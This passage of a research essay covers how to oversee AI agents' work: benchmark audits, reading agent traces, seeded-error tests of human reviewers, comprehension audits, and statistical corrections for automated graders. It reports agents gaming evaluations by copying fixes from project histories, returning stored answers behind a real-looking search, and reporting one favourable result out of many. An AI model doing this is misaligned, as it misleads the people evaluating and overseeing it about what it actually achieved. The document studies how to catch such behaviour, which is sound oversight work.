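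OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement. Within five months it had audited that one too, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. An independent audit of the full set, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. Some of the tests used to check solutions accepted only those with the same class names as the original programmers had used. Mathematics benchmarks also contain errors. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard problems, that addressed errors in 42% of them.

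Auditors found these faults by examining the tasks, but to learn how a model passed a task, they had to read what it did. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, reports a similar audit by Cursor, which makes a code editor. Claude Opus 4.8, at its maximum setting, had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of the tasks it passed. When Cursor blocked both routes, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor sells a competing model, but that model's score dropped by a similar amount.

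The two results measure different things. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of the original score (63% of 87.1), but blocking retrieval lowered the score by only 14 points. The model could apparently solve about three quarters of the tasks where it had retrieved a fix without looking up the answer. The traces showed the copying, but Cursor needed a rerun to find out how much it had inflated the score.

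The original 87.1% was also suspicious in itself, because a model shouldn't be able to score above 85% fairly if at least 15% of the tasks are unsolvable. As with The AI Scientist-v2's perfect accuracy on mislabelled data, a reader could have spotted the problem from the score alone, but only if she knew the highest score that was fairly achievable.

Fei and colleagues found two more invalid passes by reading traces and code. One task asked an agent to learn from data how to solve a family of equations. The instructions mentioned the exact solution to one of them, so the agent submitted that formula without opening the training data, and its error was close to zero. Another task asked for a search through possible designs for correcting errors in a quantum computer. The agent's program contained a real search, but it returned a stored answer unless someone changed a setting. The agent explained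 this in the program's comments, which a reviewer could have found within a minute, but someone who checked only the score, or only that the program contained a search, would have passed it.

### Reading a trace or a model's summary of it

Traces take a long time to read. The runs that Fei and colleagues studied averaged 92 steps. At one minute per step, a person would need about an hour and a half to read each run, and over 1,200 hours to read all 800. Wang and colleagues left out seven traces of more than 200,000 characters because they thought neither a person nor a model reads that much in one pass. A trace that long would take more than two hours to read at a normal speed, and logs are harder to read than prose.

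Skipping to the end of the trace doesn't help reviewers much. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through, and the failure became visible after another two thirds of the run. A reviewer who starts from the failure has to work back through most of the log to find the error.

Another model can summarise the trace cheaply, but its summary is one more aggregate report. Fei and colleagues' judge had access to every file but missed about a fifth of the failures that experts had found. In Queen and colleagues' study, an audit agent claimed there was a numerical error, then withdrew the claim when a participant pointed to a figure that contradicted it. Someone who had only the agent's written summary would have had no reason to object.

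Models are more useful for finding evidence than for replacing it. Fei and colleagues required their judge to cite a log line, file name, piece of code or exact number for every problem it reported. A person can check such a reference in a few minutes, but the judge recorded 12,712 failures in 800 runs, or about 16 per run. If each took five minutes to check, a reviewer would need 80 minutes per run, almost as long as reading the whole trace would take.

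She can save more time by asking only about the few claims that matter. For a paper's main result, she might ask the model which run produced it, how many other runs addressed the same question, and what the agent changed after seeing the test scores. If each answer comes with a reference, checking all three might take fifteen minutes. These questions would have exposed the agent that tried 20 filters and reported one.

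References lead a reviewer only to problems the model noticed, so people also have to read a random sample of complete traces without seeing the model's findings first.

Some checks take little work. Wang and colleagues ran a simple text search over a public collection of failed runs. In 26 of the 58 runs with hand-built agents, a content filter had stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. People had already labelled which agent was at fault in each run, and in most of these 26 they had blamed an agent other than the lead agent. Once someone has seen the problem and knows what to search for, a team can automatically search every trace for the error messages it leaves.

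### The least evidence that exposes each error

Even a full trace is not enough when the agent's error was to omit a check. In its biology project, DiscoveryAgent reported that a class of highly connected genes was unusually rich in possible drug targets. But scientists have studied some genes far more than others, and a well-studied gene is more likely to appear on a list of drug targets. Queen and colleagues reran the analysis, adjusting for how much was known about each gene, and only the link with small-molecule drugs held up. The original trace did not include this adjusted analysis, so nobody could have learned the result by reading it.

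The table lists the cheapest evidence that can expose each kind of error. It assumes a reviewer who knows what to look for.

| Error | Least evidence | What the reviewer does with it |
|---|---|---|
| An impossible result, such as 100% accuracy on data with 20% wrong labels | Score | Compares it with the highest score an honest method could reach |
| A flawed design that the paper describes, such as biased assignment of patients | Report | Reads the method section critically |
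| A headline that the agent's own review rejects | Report, if it includes the review | Compares the abstract with the review |
| A described method that the program does not use | Code | Compares it with the method section |
| Test data mixed into the training data by the program | Code | Follows the data from loading to scoring |
| A stored answer in place of a real search | Code | Checks which part of the program runs by default |
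| One good result picked from many attempts | Full trace | Counts the runs that addressed the same question |
| An answer that the agent looked up | Full trace | Checks which files and websites it opened |
| A grader that rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones | Full trace | Reads a random sample of answers beside their grades |
| A score that looked-up answers have inflated by an unknown amount | Rerun | Blocks access to the answers and scores the agent again |
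| A missing control or comparison | Rerun | Repeats the analysis with the control included |

A team can use the lower half of the table only if it saved the trace while the loop was running. Outside reviewers often don't have the trace. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released execution traces or the random seeds needed to repeat a run. Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. A company can apply the same rule internally by accepting an agent's report only if the trace behind it is complete and the report identifies the run that produced each main claim.

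## Testing whether reviewers catch errors and understand the work

A complete trace is useful only if the person who reads it can recognise an error. The approval record might look the same whether the two engineers in the running example read 30 code changes a week carefully or clicked "approve" on all 30 without finding a fault. The team has to test the engineers as well as the agents to learn what the engineers' review achieves.

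### Why an approval step may do nothing

Sometimes a reviewer can't check the work in the time she has. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) makes this argument about policing. An older AI tool might give an officer a risk score, which she weighs against information the tool doesn't have. A language model writes the analysis she would have written. To find an error in it, she has to know the right analysis already or work it out herself, which uses up the time the model was supposed to save.

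This is too strong as a general rule, because checking work often takes less effort than doing it. A researcher can compare a number with its log line in a minute, even if the agent spent a day producing the number. The argument is much stronger for open-ended conclusions, where there is no log line to look up.

Other reviewers are able to check the work but stop doing it. People who supervise a system that is usually right tend to check it less (automation complacency) and to accept its answer over other evidence (automation bias). *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites work by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found both effects in experts as well as novices and found that training did little to remove them. A reviewer's confidence is also poor evidence that the review works. In a controlled study by Perry and colleagues, which Ghanem also cites, people with an AI assistant wrote less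 secure code than people without one but were more likely to believe that their code was secure.

In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for banks whose software requires a person to approve every important action. If the logs show that the reviewer approves these actions by reflex, the bank would have to classify the agent as one that acts without approval. The evidence would include how long the reviewer takes and how often they edit or reject a proposal.

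Such logs can reveal when a reviewer isn't looking at the changes, but not whether a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each one finds its faults. To test that, the team needs changes with faults it already knows about.

### The seeded-error test

A seeded-error test measures a reviewer's catch rate by inserting known faults into her ordinary work, much as the *BMJ* trial did with papers. The team with 200 code changes a week could run one like this:

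1. Someone other than the engineers takes a few correct changes and puts a realistic fault in each, such as a script that drops failed runs before calculating an average.
2. That person mixes them with changes that another expert has confirmed are sound, and sends everything through the normal queue with the normal logs.
3. The engineers know that tests take place, but not which changes contain a seeded fault.
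4. The organiser records what the engineers flag, then withdraws every seeded change before it can reach the codebase.

The results give two rates:

catch rate = seeded faults found ÷ seeded faults reviewed

false alarm rate = sound changes flagged ÷ sound changes reviewed

The false alarm rate matters because, without it, an engineer who rejects everything would score 100%. Engineers should also have to say what is wrong, so that rejecting a faulty change for its untidy formatting doesn't count as catching the error.

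If two of the 30 changes the engineers read each week have a seeded fault, the engineers will see 26 such faults in a quarter. If they find 13, the estimated catch rate is 50%, but with so few faults the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 68%. One quarter's data is enough to distinguish careful reading from reflex approval, but not to detect a decline from 60% to 50%. The test also takes up about 7% of the engineers' reading time.

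Seeding faults may improve the review it measures. Ghanem recommends it partly to keep reviewers checking, because he says the experts that Parasuraman and Manzey describe became vigilant again when the system's reliability varied. Seeding many faults in a single week each year would therefore overstate how well reviewers normally perform, since they would be more alert that week. Seeding a few at a time throughout the year avoids this by making the test part of normal working conditions.

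It is harder to make the seeded faults resemble the agents' own. Suppose half the team's tasks are easy and half are hard. On easy tasks, the agents are wrong 1% of the time and the engineers miss 10% of the errors. On hard tasks, the agents are wrong 9% of the time and the engineers miss 70%. The averages are a 5% error rate and a 40% miss rate, which suggest that 5% × 40%, or 2%, of all outputs contain an error that gets past review. The true figure is

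½ × (1% × 10%) + ½ × (9% × 70%) = 3.2%.

The extra 1.2 points are the covariance between the two rates. It is positive here because the agents and the engineers do badly on the same tasks. Ghanem measures the effect with a coincident-failure ratio:

ρ = miss rate on the agents' own errors ÷ miss rate on independently seeded errors.

Here the engineers miss 64% of the agents' own errors (3.2 out of 5), so ρ is 64 ÷ 40, or 1.6. A test that spread seeded faults evenly over all the tasks would give a catch rate of 60%, even though the engineers catch only 36% of the agents' errors.

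The team can reduce this problem by copying faults that agents have actually made and placing them in the kinds of tasks where agents tend to fail. But the team's records contain only the errors that somebody found, so an expert should occasionally reread a random sample of approved work from scratch. Ghanem also advises changing the set of faults regularly, since anyone who learns the set can prepare for it. His article is conceptual, and he reports no measured ρ for human reviewers.

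### Warning signs in everyday review

Between tests, a team can watch for signs that review has stopped working. Ghanem lists seven conditions for effective review, each with something to measure. Four concern what the reviewer does. The other three are that she has the evidence she needs, isn't on the team whose work she reviews, and can stop the system in time.

| Condition | What to measure | Example of a warning sign |
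|---|---|---|
| Competence | Catch rate on seeded errors without AI help | The rate falls each quarter |
| Time | Typical review time, compared with the time a competent reviewer needs | Forty seconds on a change that takes ten minutes to read |
| Judgement before verdict | Share of decisions recorded before the reviewer sees the machine's verdict, and how often the two disagree | She sees the verdict first and never disagrees |
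| Vigilance | Override rate, compared with the system's measured error rate | Overrides are much rarer than errors |

The last comparison needs only a little arithmetic. Suppose a system is wrong 5% of the time, and the person who reviews all its outputs overrides 0.5% of them. In 2,000 outputs there are about 100 errors and 10 overrides. Even if every override corrected an error, she caught 10 of the 100. In general,

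catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ error rate,

so hers is at most 0.5 ÷ 5, or 10%. If half of her overrides changed correct work, it is only 5%. Edits that fix an error count as overrides here, or the limit will be too low.

Comparing a reviewer's override rate with the error rate can show that she misses errors, but not that she catches them. If 5% of outputs contain errors, a reviewer who overrides 5% might be catching every error, or she might be spoiling correct work and catching none. The error rate must also be measured independently of the reviewer's decisions. If she overrides only 0.5% of outputs and the team estimates the error rate from those overrides, it will get 0.5% and conclude that she catches everything.

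Too little time can make good review impossible. A reviewer with ten hours a week for 200 outputs has three minutes for each. If a proper reading takes 15 minutes, she could read only 40 properly. If she caught 80% of the errors in those 40, she would find 16% of all the errors. Spending three minutes on every output would be better only if it caught more than that. Ghanem predicts that careful sampling will beat item-by-item approval when volume is high, but presents this as a hypothesis for others to test.

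He also predicts that a reviewer will miss more of the machine's errors if she sees its verdict before forming her own. He cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that people relied less on a system's wrong answers when they had to commit to a judgement first. A team could test this on its own evaluation loop with transcripts that the automated grader had scored wrongly. It would show the reviewer the grader's score either before or after she gave her own, choosing the order at random. If she corrected 70% of the wrong scores when she scored first and 40% when she saw the grader's score first, seeing it early would have lowered her catch rate by 30 percentage points.

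### When a clearer display makes reviewers more confident

When review is poor, teams often respond by giving reviewers a better display of what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach in three user studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants used Magentic-UI, a system that shows users a log, with screenshots, of the steps its agent takes as it browses the web and runs code.

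In the opening study, participants ran several tasks at once with the standard display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer. Another saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

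Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then made three kinds of summary of the log by hand and asked people to judge finished tasks, two thirds of which had wrong answers. People recognized 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 52% with a short text linked to screenshots. They recognized 65% with a specification, which listed what a correct answer needed and what the agent had assumed, but took about two minutes longer per task. Each kind of summary was used with a different set of tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier.

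Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still copy the wrong price from the right page.

For the final study, the researchers built the specification into the full log and linked each requirement to its evidence. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half with this display and half with the original. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below were calculated from the published averages.

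| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught exactly as many errors with the new display as before. They seemed to catch them faster, though with so few participants that could be chance. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right. The display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had logged as met, even when it wasn't, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks added to the false confidence.

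These participants knew that their job was to find mistakes, and they had the full log, a browser, and about five minutes per answer. They still missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Reviewers in everyday work may well miss more, because errors are usually rarer and they have other things to do, although they would also know their own projects better than these participants knew their assigned tasks. A team that asked its reviewers whether the new display helped would probably have adopted it, since participants liked it and felt surer of their answers. Other kinds of help do raise the catch rate, as the audit agent did in the DiscoveryAgent study, but a team needs to test reviewers on known errors to tell which kinds work.

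### Comprehension audits

A reviewer can catch seeded faults in individual code changes without understanding the overall project. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing this understanding directly with comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to independent auditors.

The auditors choose a contribution, which could be a finished experiment or a change to how a company trains its models. A contribution may include hundreds of agent runs, but whoever directed the work and accepted its results has to answer for all of it. The auditors pick some contributions because they are important or new, or show signs of weak review, and others at random to follow trends. They study the code, designs and results before telling the team about the audit.

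The meeting follows at short notice, so the contributors have little time to cram, and lasts up to about 90 minutes. They can use AI tools to find and display files, but not to analyse anything or generate answers. They must say which answers rest on something they learned after the work was finished. At least one contributor must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work, but no single person has to know everything.

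How much they have to know depends on the subject:

| Required depth | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, what the code does, and how the team made its research decisions |
| Good familiarity | The main findings and the analysis behind them |
| Limited | Why a trained model behaves as it does, which the field as a whole can't yet explain |

The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for fixing minor gaps, or a fail. After a fail, the contributors stop developing the work, and the company pauses the release of any system that depends on it, including releases for internal use. The pause lasts until the auditors verify that the team has closed the gap. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the same restrictions apply until it does. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must roll back the affected releases. Teams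 can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place while the appeal is pending.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two invented cases. In one, a team has built software that trains many versions of a model, scores them, and automatically passes the best one to other teams. The team lead explains the design well. When the auditor asks about runs that stop early, he says the software excludes them. A colleague opens the code and finds that it fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knows whether one ever has. The team fails, although every code change had passed its tests and had a reviewer.

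In the other case, an engineer saw a six-point swing on one benchmark, reran the test, got a normal result, and reported the normal result. When questioned, she can't justify discarding the first run. She passes because she understands what she did and why her reasoning was weak. The auditors only recommend better practice.

This deliberate choice limits what a pass means. A team can pass with a wrong conclusion if it understands how it got there. The standard is also lower for findings and analysis than for code, although conclusions that went beyond the evidence were among the main faults in the rejected papers from nearly autonomous agents. So a comprehension audit can reveal that nobody knows how unfinished runs are scored, but it can't replace seeded-error tests, which can reveal that reviewers approve conclusions the data don't support.

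### Evidence that attention and skill are declining

Bodkin and colleagues examined whether people are paying less attention to code by analysing pull requests (proposed code changes) in 2,135 open-source repositories from AI developers and other organisations with notable AI projects. In early 2024, human reviewers left 3.96 comments per thousand lines in the changes they reviewed. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 1.44 for changes with traceable AI use and 1.82 for the rest. Among changes without traceable AI use, the share that got any human review hardly changed, at just under 80%.

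Comments fell less per change than per line because changes became longer. The average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to about 600 without detected AI use and 770 with it. Based on the published totals, comments per reviewed change fell by roughly a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.1.

The biggest gap in review was for accounts that merged at least 300 changes in a quarter, typically with automation tools. People reviewed about half of those accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. Part of this drop comes from newer repositories, since the June 2026 figure was 44% among repositories active throughout the study.

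Comment counts are only a rough guide to attention. A reviewer may read carefully and have nothing to say, or an AI reviewer may already have dealt with the small problems. The line counts also include software-generated files that nobody needs to read. Comments fell by about half even where the researchers found no trace of AI, either because their methods miss a lot of AI use or because something else was also changing. The data fit a decline in attention, but they don't measure whether more faults got through.

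In Shen and Tamkin's randomised experiments, developers who used AI learned less about a new programming library and were not significantly faster on average. The skills that suffered included reading code and debugging, which reviewers need, although an engineer with ten years' practice may lose them slowly or not at all.

A team can check whether its reviewers are losing skill by testing them on seeded errors with and without their AI tools. Suppose an engineer's catch rate with AI help stays at 75% for a year, while her unaided rate falls from 60% to 35%. Her reviews would look just as good, but she would catch fewer of the errors the tool misses. Ghanem recommends scheduling regular unaided practice to prevent this.

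### Objections to comprehension audits

Nobody has yet run a comprehension audit at a frontier laboratory, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading rules are immature. They propose a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, enough to have a 90% chance of finding a failure if one contribution in ten would fail. Auditors would grade separately, with a target of agreeing at least 90% of the time. They concede that if the pilot found no gaps, it couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the audits were ineffective. It could help to test the audits in the way that seeded errors test reviewers. The company could ask a few capable people who had no part in a project to study it with AI help for a day and then sit the audit as if they had done the work. If they passed, the audit would not be measuring the understanding that comes from directing the research.

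The audits take a lot of expert time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate about 1,000 hours from auditors and 150 from laboratory staff for 22 audits, or about 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours each, not counting the auditors' initial training. They argue that a company only needs to audit a sample, and that staff who might face an audit will take more care to understand their work. They cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more thoroughly. This argument is reasonable for the largest laboratories, but the effect might fade if each team expected an audit only once in several years. Bodkin and colleagues accept that auditors with the right expertise are scarce and that the method may be hard to extend to smaller organisations.

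An oral examination may also reward people who speak well. Bodkin and colleagues tell auditors not to grade fluency or confidence, to allow time for anxious people and non-native speakers, and to repeat answers back to confirm they understood. They rely on follow-up questions to expose a polished speaker who knows little, as happens to the team lead in their invented case. These measures seem likely to help, but the agreement target wouldn't show whether they work, because the same confident answer can impress two auditors. A company could have another expert grade a written transcript, which removes the voice and manner, and compare the grades.

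The objection most relevant to automation is that programmers already depend on tools they don't understand. Very few people who use a compiler could explain the machine instructions it produces from their program. If that is acceptable, it isn't obvious why researchers should have to understand code that an agent wrote. Bodkin and colleagues don't answer this objection. They come closest when they excuse contributors from explaining the inner workings of trained models.

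The comparison with compilers is weak for some of the work. A programming language has rules that define what each program means, and many users would notice if a popular compiler broke them. An agent has no such rules to follow when a researcher asks whether deleting duplicate documents helped. It has to decide which runs to exclude and what to compare, and those decisions can change the answer, so somebody has to know what they were. The comparison is fairer for a plotting script whose output a program checks against the logs, and nobody needs to explain that script line by line. Compared with what Bodkin and colleagues now require, an audit standard that accounted for the objection would require less knowledge of code that has a reliable test and a deeper understanding of the findings.

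## How many human labels an automated grader can replace

People have withdrawn further from marking outputs than from any other step. Bloom's developers scored only 40 transcripts by hand and left thousands to a model. Each of those 40 scores is a human label, a mark that a person gives to one output. A team can estimate an agent's true pass rate by combining a few hundred human labels with thousands of automated marks. It can also calculate how many human labels the grader saved, which is often less than half of those it would otherwise have needed.

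### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a grader passes or fails each output. Its sensitivity is the fraction of correct outputs that it passes, and its specificity is the fraction of wrong outputs that it fails. In these terms, the earlier formula for a broken grader's score becomes

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

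true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If the grader has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%, and it passes 80% of an agent's outputs, the corrected rate is 0.50 ÷ 0.65, or about 77%. The error is larger for weaker agents. This grader would pass 56% of outputs from an agent that is right 40% of the time.

A team has to estimate the two rates from outputs that people have also marked, and this adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

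[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + t² × a(1 − a)/m₁] ÷ (a + b − 1)².

Here p is the observed rate over n automated marks, t is the corrected rate, a is the grader's sensitivity and b is its specificity. To measure a and b, people marked m₁ outputs as correct and m₀ as wrong.

With 1,000 automated marks and no correction, the example's 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points, but that margin is misleading because it ignores the grader's mistakes. If the correction uses human labels on 100 correct and 100 wrong outputs, the corrected 77% has a margin of about 7 points. Even unlimited automated marks would only reduce that margin to 6 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the human labels.

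But if people had marked 200 random outputs without the grader, the margin would also have been about 6 points, so this correction saves no labels here. Lee and colleagues calculate that a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to exceed about 85% to save labels, even in the most favourable case, where half of the outputs are correct. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

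Small errors in a grader's measured sensitivity and specificity matter most when the grader is used to detect something rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs taken from different reviews were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model's sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%, and the study used those rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. If 5% of the pairs were truly similar, the model would label 7.4% as similar. But with a specificity of 93%, it would label nearly that many as similar even if none were. The 96.8% figure comes from 94 dissimilar pairs, which are too few to rule out a specificity of 93%.

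### Why last month's error rates may not apply

A grader's two rates can be measured once and reused for every new version of an agent only if the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on each version's outputs.

Suppose an old agent and a new one are both right 70% of the time. The grader's sensitivity is 95% for both, but its specificity falls from 70% for the old agent to 60% for the new one, whose wrong answers look more convincing. The observed pass rate rises from 75.5% to 78.5%, although the agent hasn't improved. Correcting the new agent's pass rate with the old sensitivity and specificity gives 74.6%, which turns a false gain of 3 points into one of 4.6. The false gain grows because the correction divides it by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 0.65 here. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often, so reusing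 old rates distorts the estimate most when the grader is poor.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an extreme case in the biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but it was 12.7 points behind on the raw marks from the grader, Mistral Large. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened the gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded any lead for Gemma. The grader's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Fiedler recommends that anyone comparing models this way report J for each model and the difference between the two, all with intervals.

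The same problem occurs with successive versions of real agents. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared 20 pairs of coding-agent versions on 250 problems from SWE-bench Verified, using the projects' tests as the reference. The graders saw only the problem and the proposed fix. Reusing rates measured on the old version raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Some of that increase is sampling noise, which the correction also divides by J. Li had to discard about a quarter of the resampled datasets because at least one J that the correction needed was zero or negative.

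Li also found that graders accepted more failed fixes from stronger agents. The benchmark's faulty tests may explain part of this, because they may have rejected some correct fixes, and a stronger agent would presumably write more of those. Li had another model adjudicate a sample, but people have yet to review the fixes independently. Test faults can't explain a second case, in which one grader reversed a nine-point gap between two customer-service agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the official score ignored.

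Changing the grader or its prompt also makes the old rates unusable. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) had models of different strengths mark 120 episodes that people had already labelled. Adding the policy document to the prompt made no difference to a weaker grader but made the strongest one too strict. After either change, a team can keep its human labels, but it has to run the new grader on the same outputs and recalculate the rates.

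### Prediction-powered inference

The correction above uses human labels only to measure the grader. If people marked a random sample of the agent's outputs, those labels are also a direct estimate of the pass rate. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses them for both purposes. Suppose an agent has produced 10,000 outputs:

1. The grader marks all of them. People mark 200 chosen at random.
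2. On the 9,800 that people haven't marked, the grader passes 80%.
3. On the other 200, the grader passes 79% and people pass 76%, so the grader is 3 points too generous.
4. The estimate is 80% − 3 points, or 77%.

In general, with N outputs marked only by the grader and n marked by both,

estimate = average grader mark on the N + average of (human mark − grader mark) on the n

variance = Var(grader mark)/N + Var(human mark − grader mark)/n.

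The first term is close to zero when N is large. The second is small if the grader usually agrees with people, because then most of the differences are zero. For the grader in the running example, the margin of error is 4.6 points, compared with 5.8 from the 200 human labels alone.

A poor grader can make the estimate worse than it would be with human labels alone. A later version, PPI++, avoids this by multiplying the grader's contribution by a weight, which falls towards zero as the grader becomes less informative. With the best weight and many automated marks, the number of human labels needed for a given precision falls by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between human and grader marks. In the example, ρ² is 0.47, so the 200 labels give the same precision as about 370 would without the grader.

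The table shows how many human labels, combined with an automated grader, would match the precision of 1,000 human labels alone. The figures hold if half of the outputs are correct, the grader is equally accurate on correct and incorrect outputs, and it grades far more outputs than people do.

| Correlation with human marks | Grader's accuracy | Labels needed without a weight | Labels needed with the best weight |
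|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95% | 200 | 190 |
| 0.7 | 85% | 600 | 510 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 1,400 | 910 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that PPI++ makes better use of human labels than the Rogan–Gladen correction does. But PPI++ needs fresh labels for each agent. Lee and colleagues point out that if the labels come from an earlier batch with a different true pass rate, prediction-powered inference can be biased even when the grader's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, while the Rogan–Gladen correction still works. Rogan–Gladen could therefore have a real advantage for a team that releases a new version every week, but only if the team has evidence that sensitivity and specificity are stable, which requires some labels from each version.

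In Fiedler's biology case, PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly found Gemma ahead, but estimated its lead at about 15 points, three times the actual lead. A grader with a J near zero adds little to the human labels under any method.

All these methods also treat the human labels as correct. If the people who supply the labels miss a third of the wrong answers, the corrected pass rate will be too high, and its margin of error won't reflect this. Testing reviewers with seeded errors therefore matters even more when 200 of their labels determine the score for 10,000 outputs.

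### Why the saving often stops at half

A grader helps least on a team's newest and best agent, which is usually where the team most wants to save labels. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a grader's marks are right no more often than the model's answers, ρ² is at most one half. The grader can then at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many outputs it marks.

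A high rate of agreement with people doesn't show that a grader saves many labels. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, and the grader makes 100 mistakes, so it agrees with people 90% of the time. At best, the grader fails all 100 wrong answers and also fails 100 right ones, so half of the answers it fails are correct. Here ρ² is 0.44, and a team would need 556 labels instead of 1,000. If the grader's mistakes were split evenly between right and wrong answers, the agreement rate would be the same, but the team would need about 800 labels.

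The proof assumes pass-or-fail marks, human labels on a random sample, and an estimate that is unbiased whatever the grader's error rates. Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for PPI when the grader gives a probability instead of a verdict. In their experiments with models from 2024, on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, pass-or-fail grading saved more than half of the human labels only when leading models graded a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Better models don't remove the limit, because it depends on how the grader compares with the model it marks.

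The main way to get more from human labels is to make grading easier than answering. If the grader makes only a fraction ε of the model's mistakes, the limit on how much it can multiply the effective number of human labels rises from 2 to 2/ε. Suppose an agent fails 20% of its tasks, and a grader with a reference solution is wrong on 4%. The limit is then tenfold, but the actual gain would be between four- and fivefold, depending on which mistakes the grader makes, so 200 labels with the grader would be as useful as 800 to 1,000 without it. A grader that can run the code or read the trace may have a similar advantage. But judging an answer to an open research question, like those Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents, may take as much expertise as producing it.

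Adding assumptions is another way around the limit. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds information about the grader's true and false positive rates into the estimate and can let those rates differ between groups of outputs. Accurate information could save more labels than the theorem allows, but if it comes from an older agent, the estimate can go wrong in the way Li describes. Dorner and colleagues also tried dividing the questions into groups and sampling from each, but at the frontier the grader still rarely cut the number of labels needed by more than half.

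For choosing between two versions of an agent, the saving is usually smaller still. Both versions tend to succeed on the same tasks, so the comparison depends on the few where they differ. Li shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, if a grader makes each label worth 1 + g labels when measuring one version, it makes each worth

1 + g × (1 − r) ÷ (1 − e)

when comparing two. Here r is the correlation between the two versions' results across tasks, and e is the correlation between the grader's errors on them. If g is 1, r is 0.6 and e is 0.2, the factor falls from 2 to 1.5. In Li's data, with 80 labelled tasks, the grader narrowed the interval by only 5%, about as much as nine more labelled tasks would have done.

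### When a grader can take one person's place

Prediction-powered inference improves the estimate of an average, but some decisions depend on individual labels, such as whether a particular analysis goes on to the next step. In 2025, Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed the alternative annotator test for deciding whether a model can take over this kind of labeling. The test compares the model with each human annotator in turn, using the other annotators' labels as the reference.

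Suppose three people mark the same 100 transcripts for flattery. The test leaves out the first person and checks, for each transcript, whether her mark or the grader's agrees better with the other two. Ties count for both, so she might do at least as well as the grader on 82 transcripts while the grader does at least as well as her on 84. The grader succeeds against her if its result is better than hers minus an allowance, and the difference is statistically significant. The team sets the allowance in advance to reflect the lower cost of a model's marks. It then repeats the comparison for the other two people, adjusting for the number of tests, and the grader passes if it succeeds against at least half of the three.

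This test is a better basis for replacing human markers than an overall agreement rate, since it also shows how well people agree with each other. But the standard is easy to meet when people disagree a lot, and a grader can also pass by sharing their mistakes. The result applies only to the kind of outputs in the sample, so a team that replaced its markers after one test would still need some human labels to notice if a new agent's outputs were harder to mark.

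### Graders that pass hard cases on

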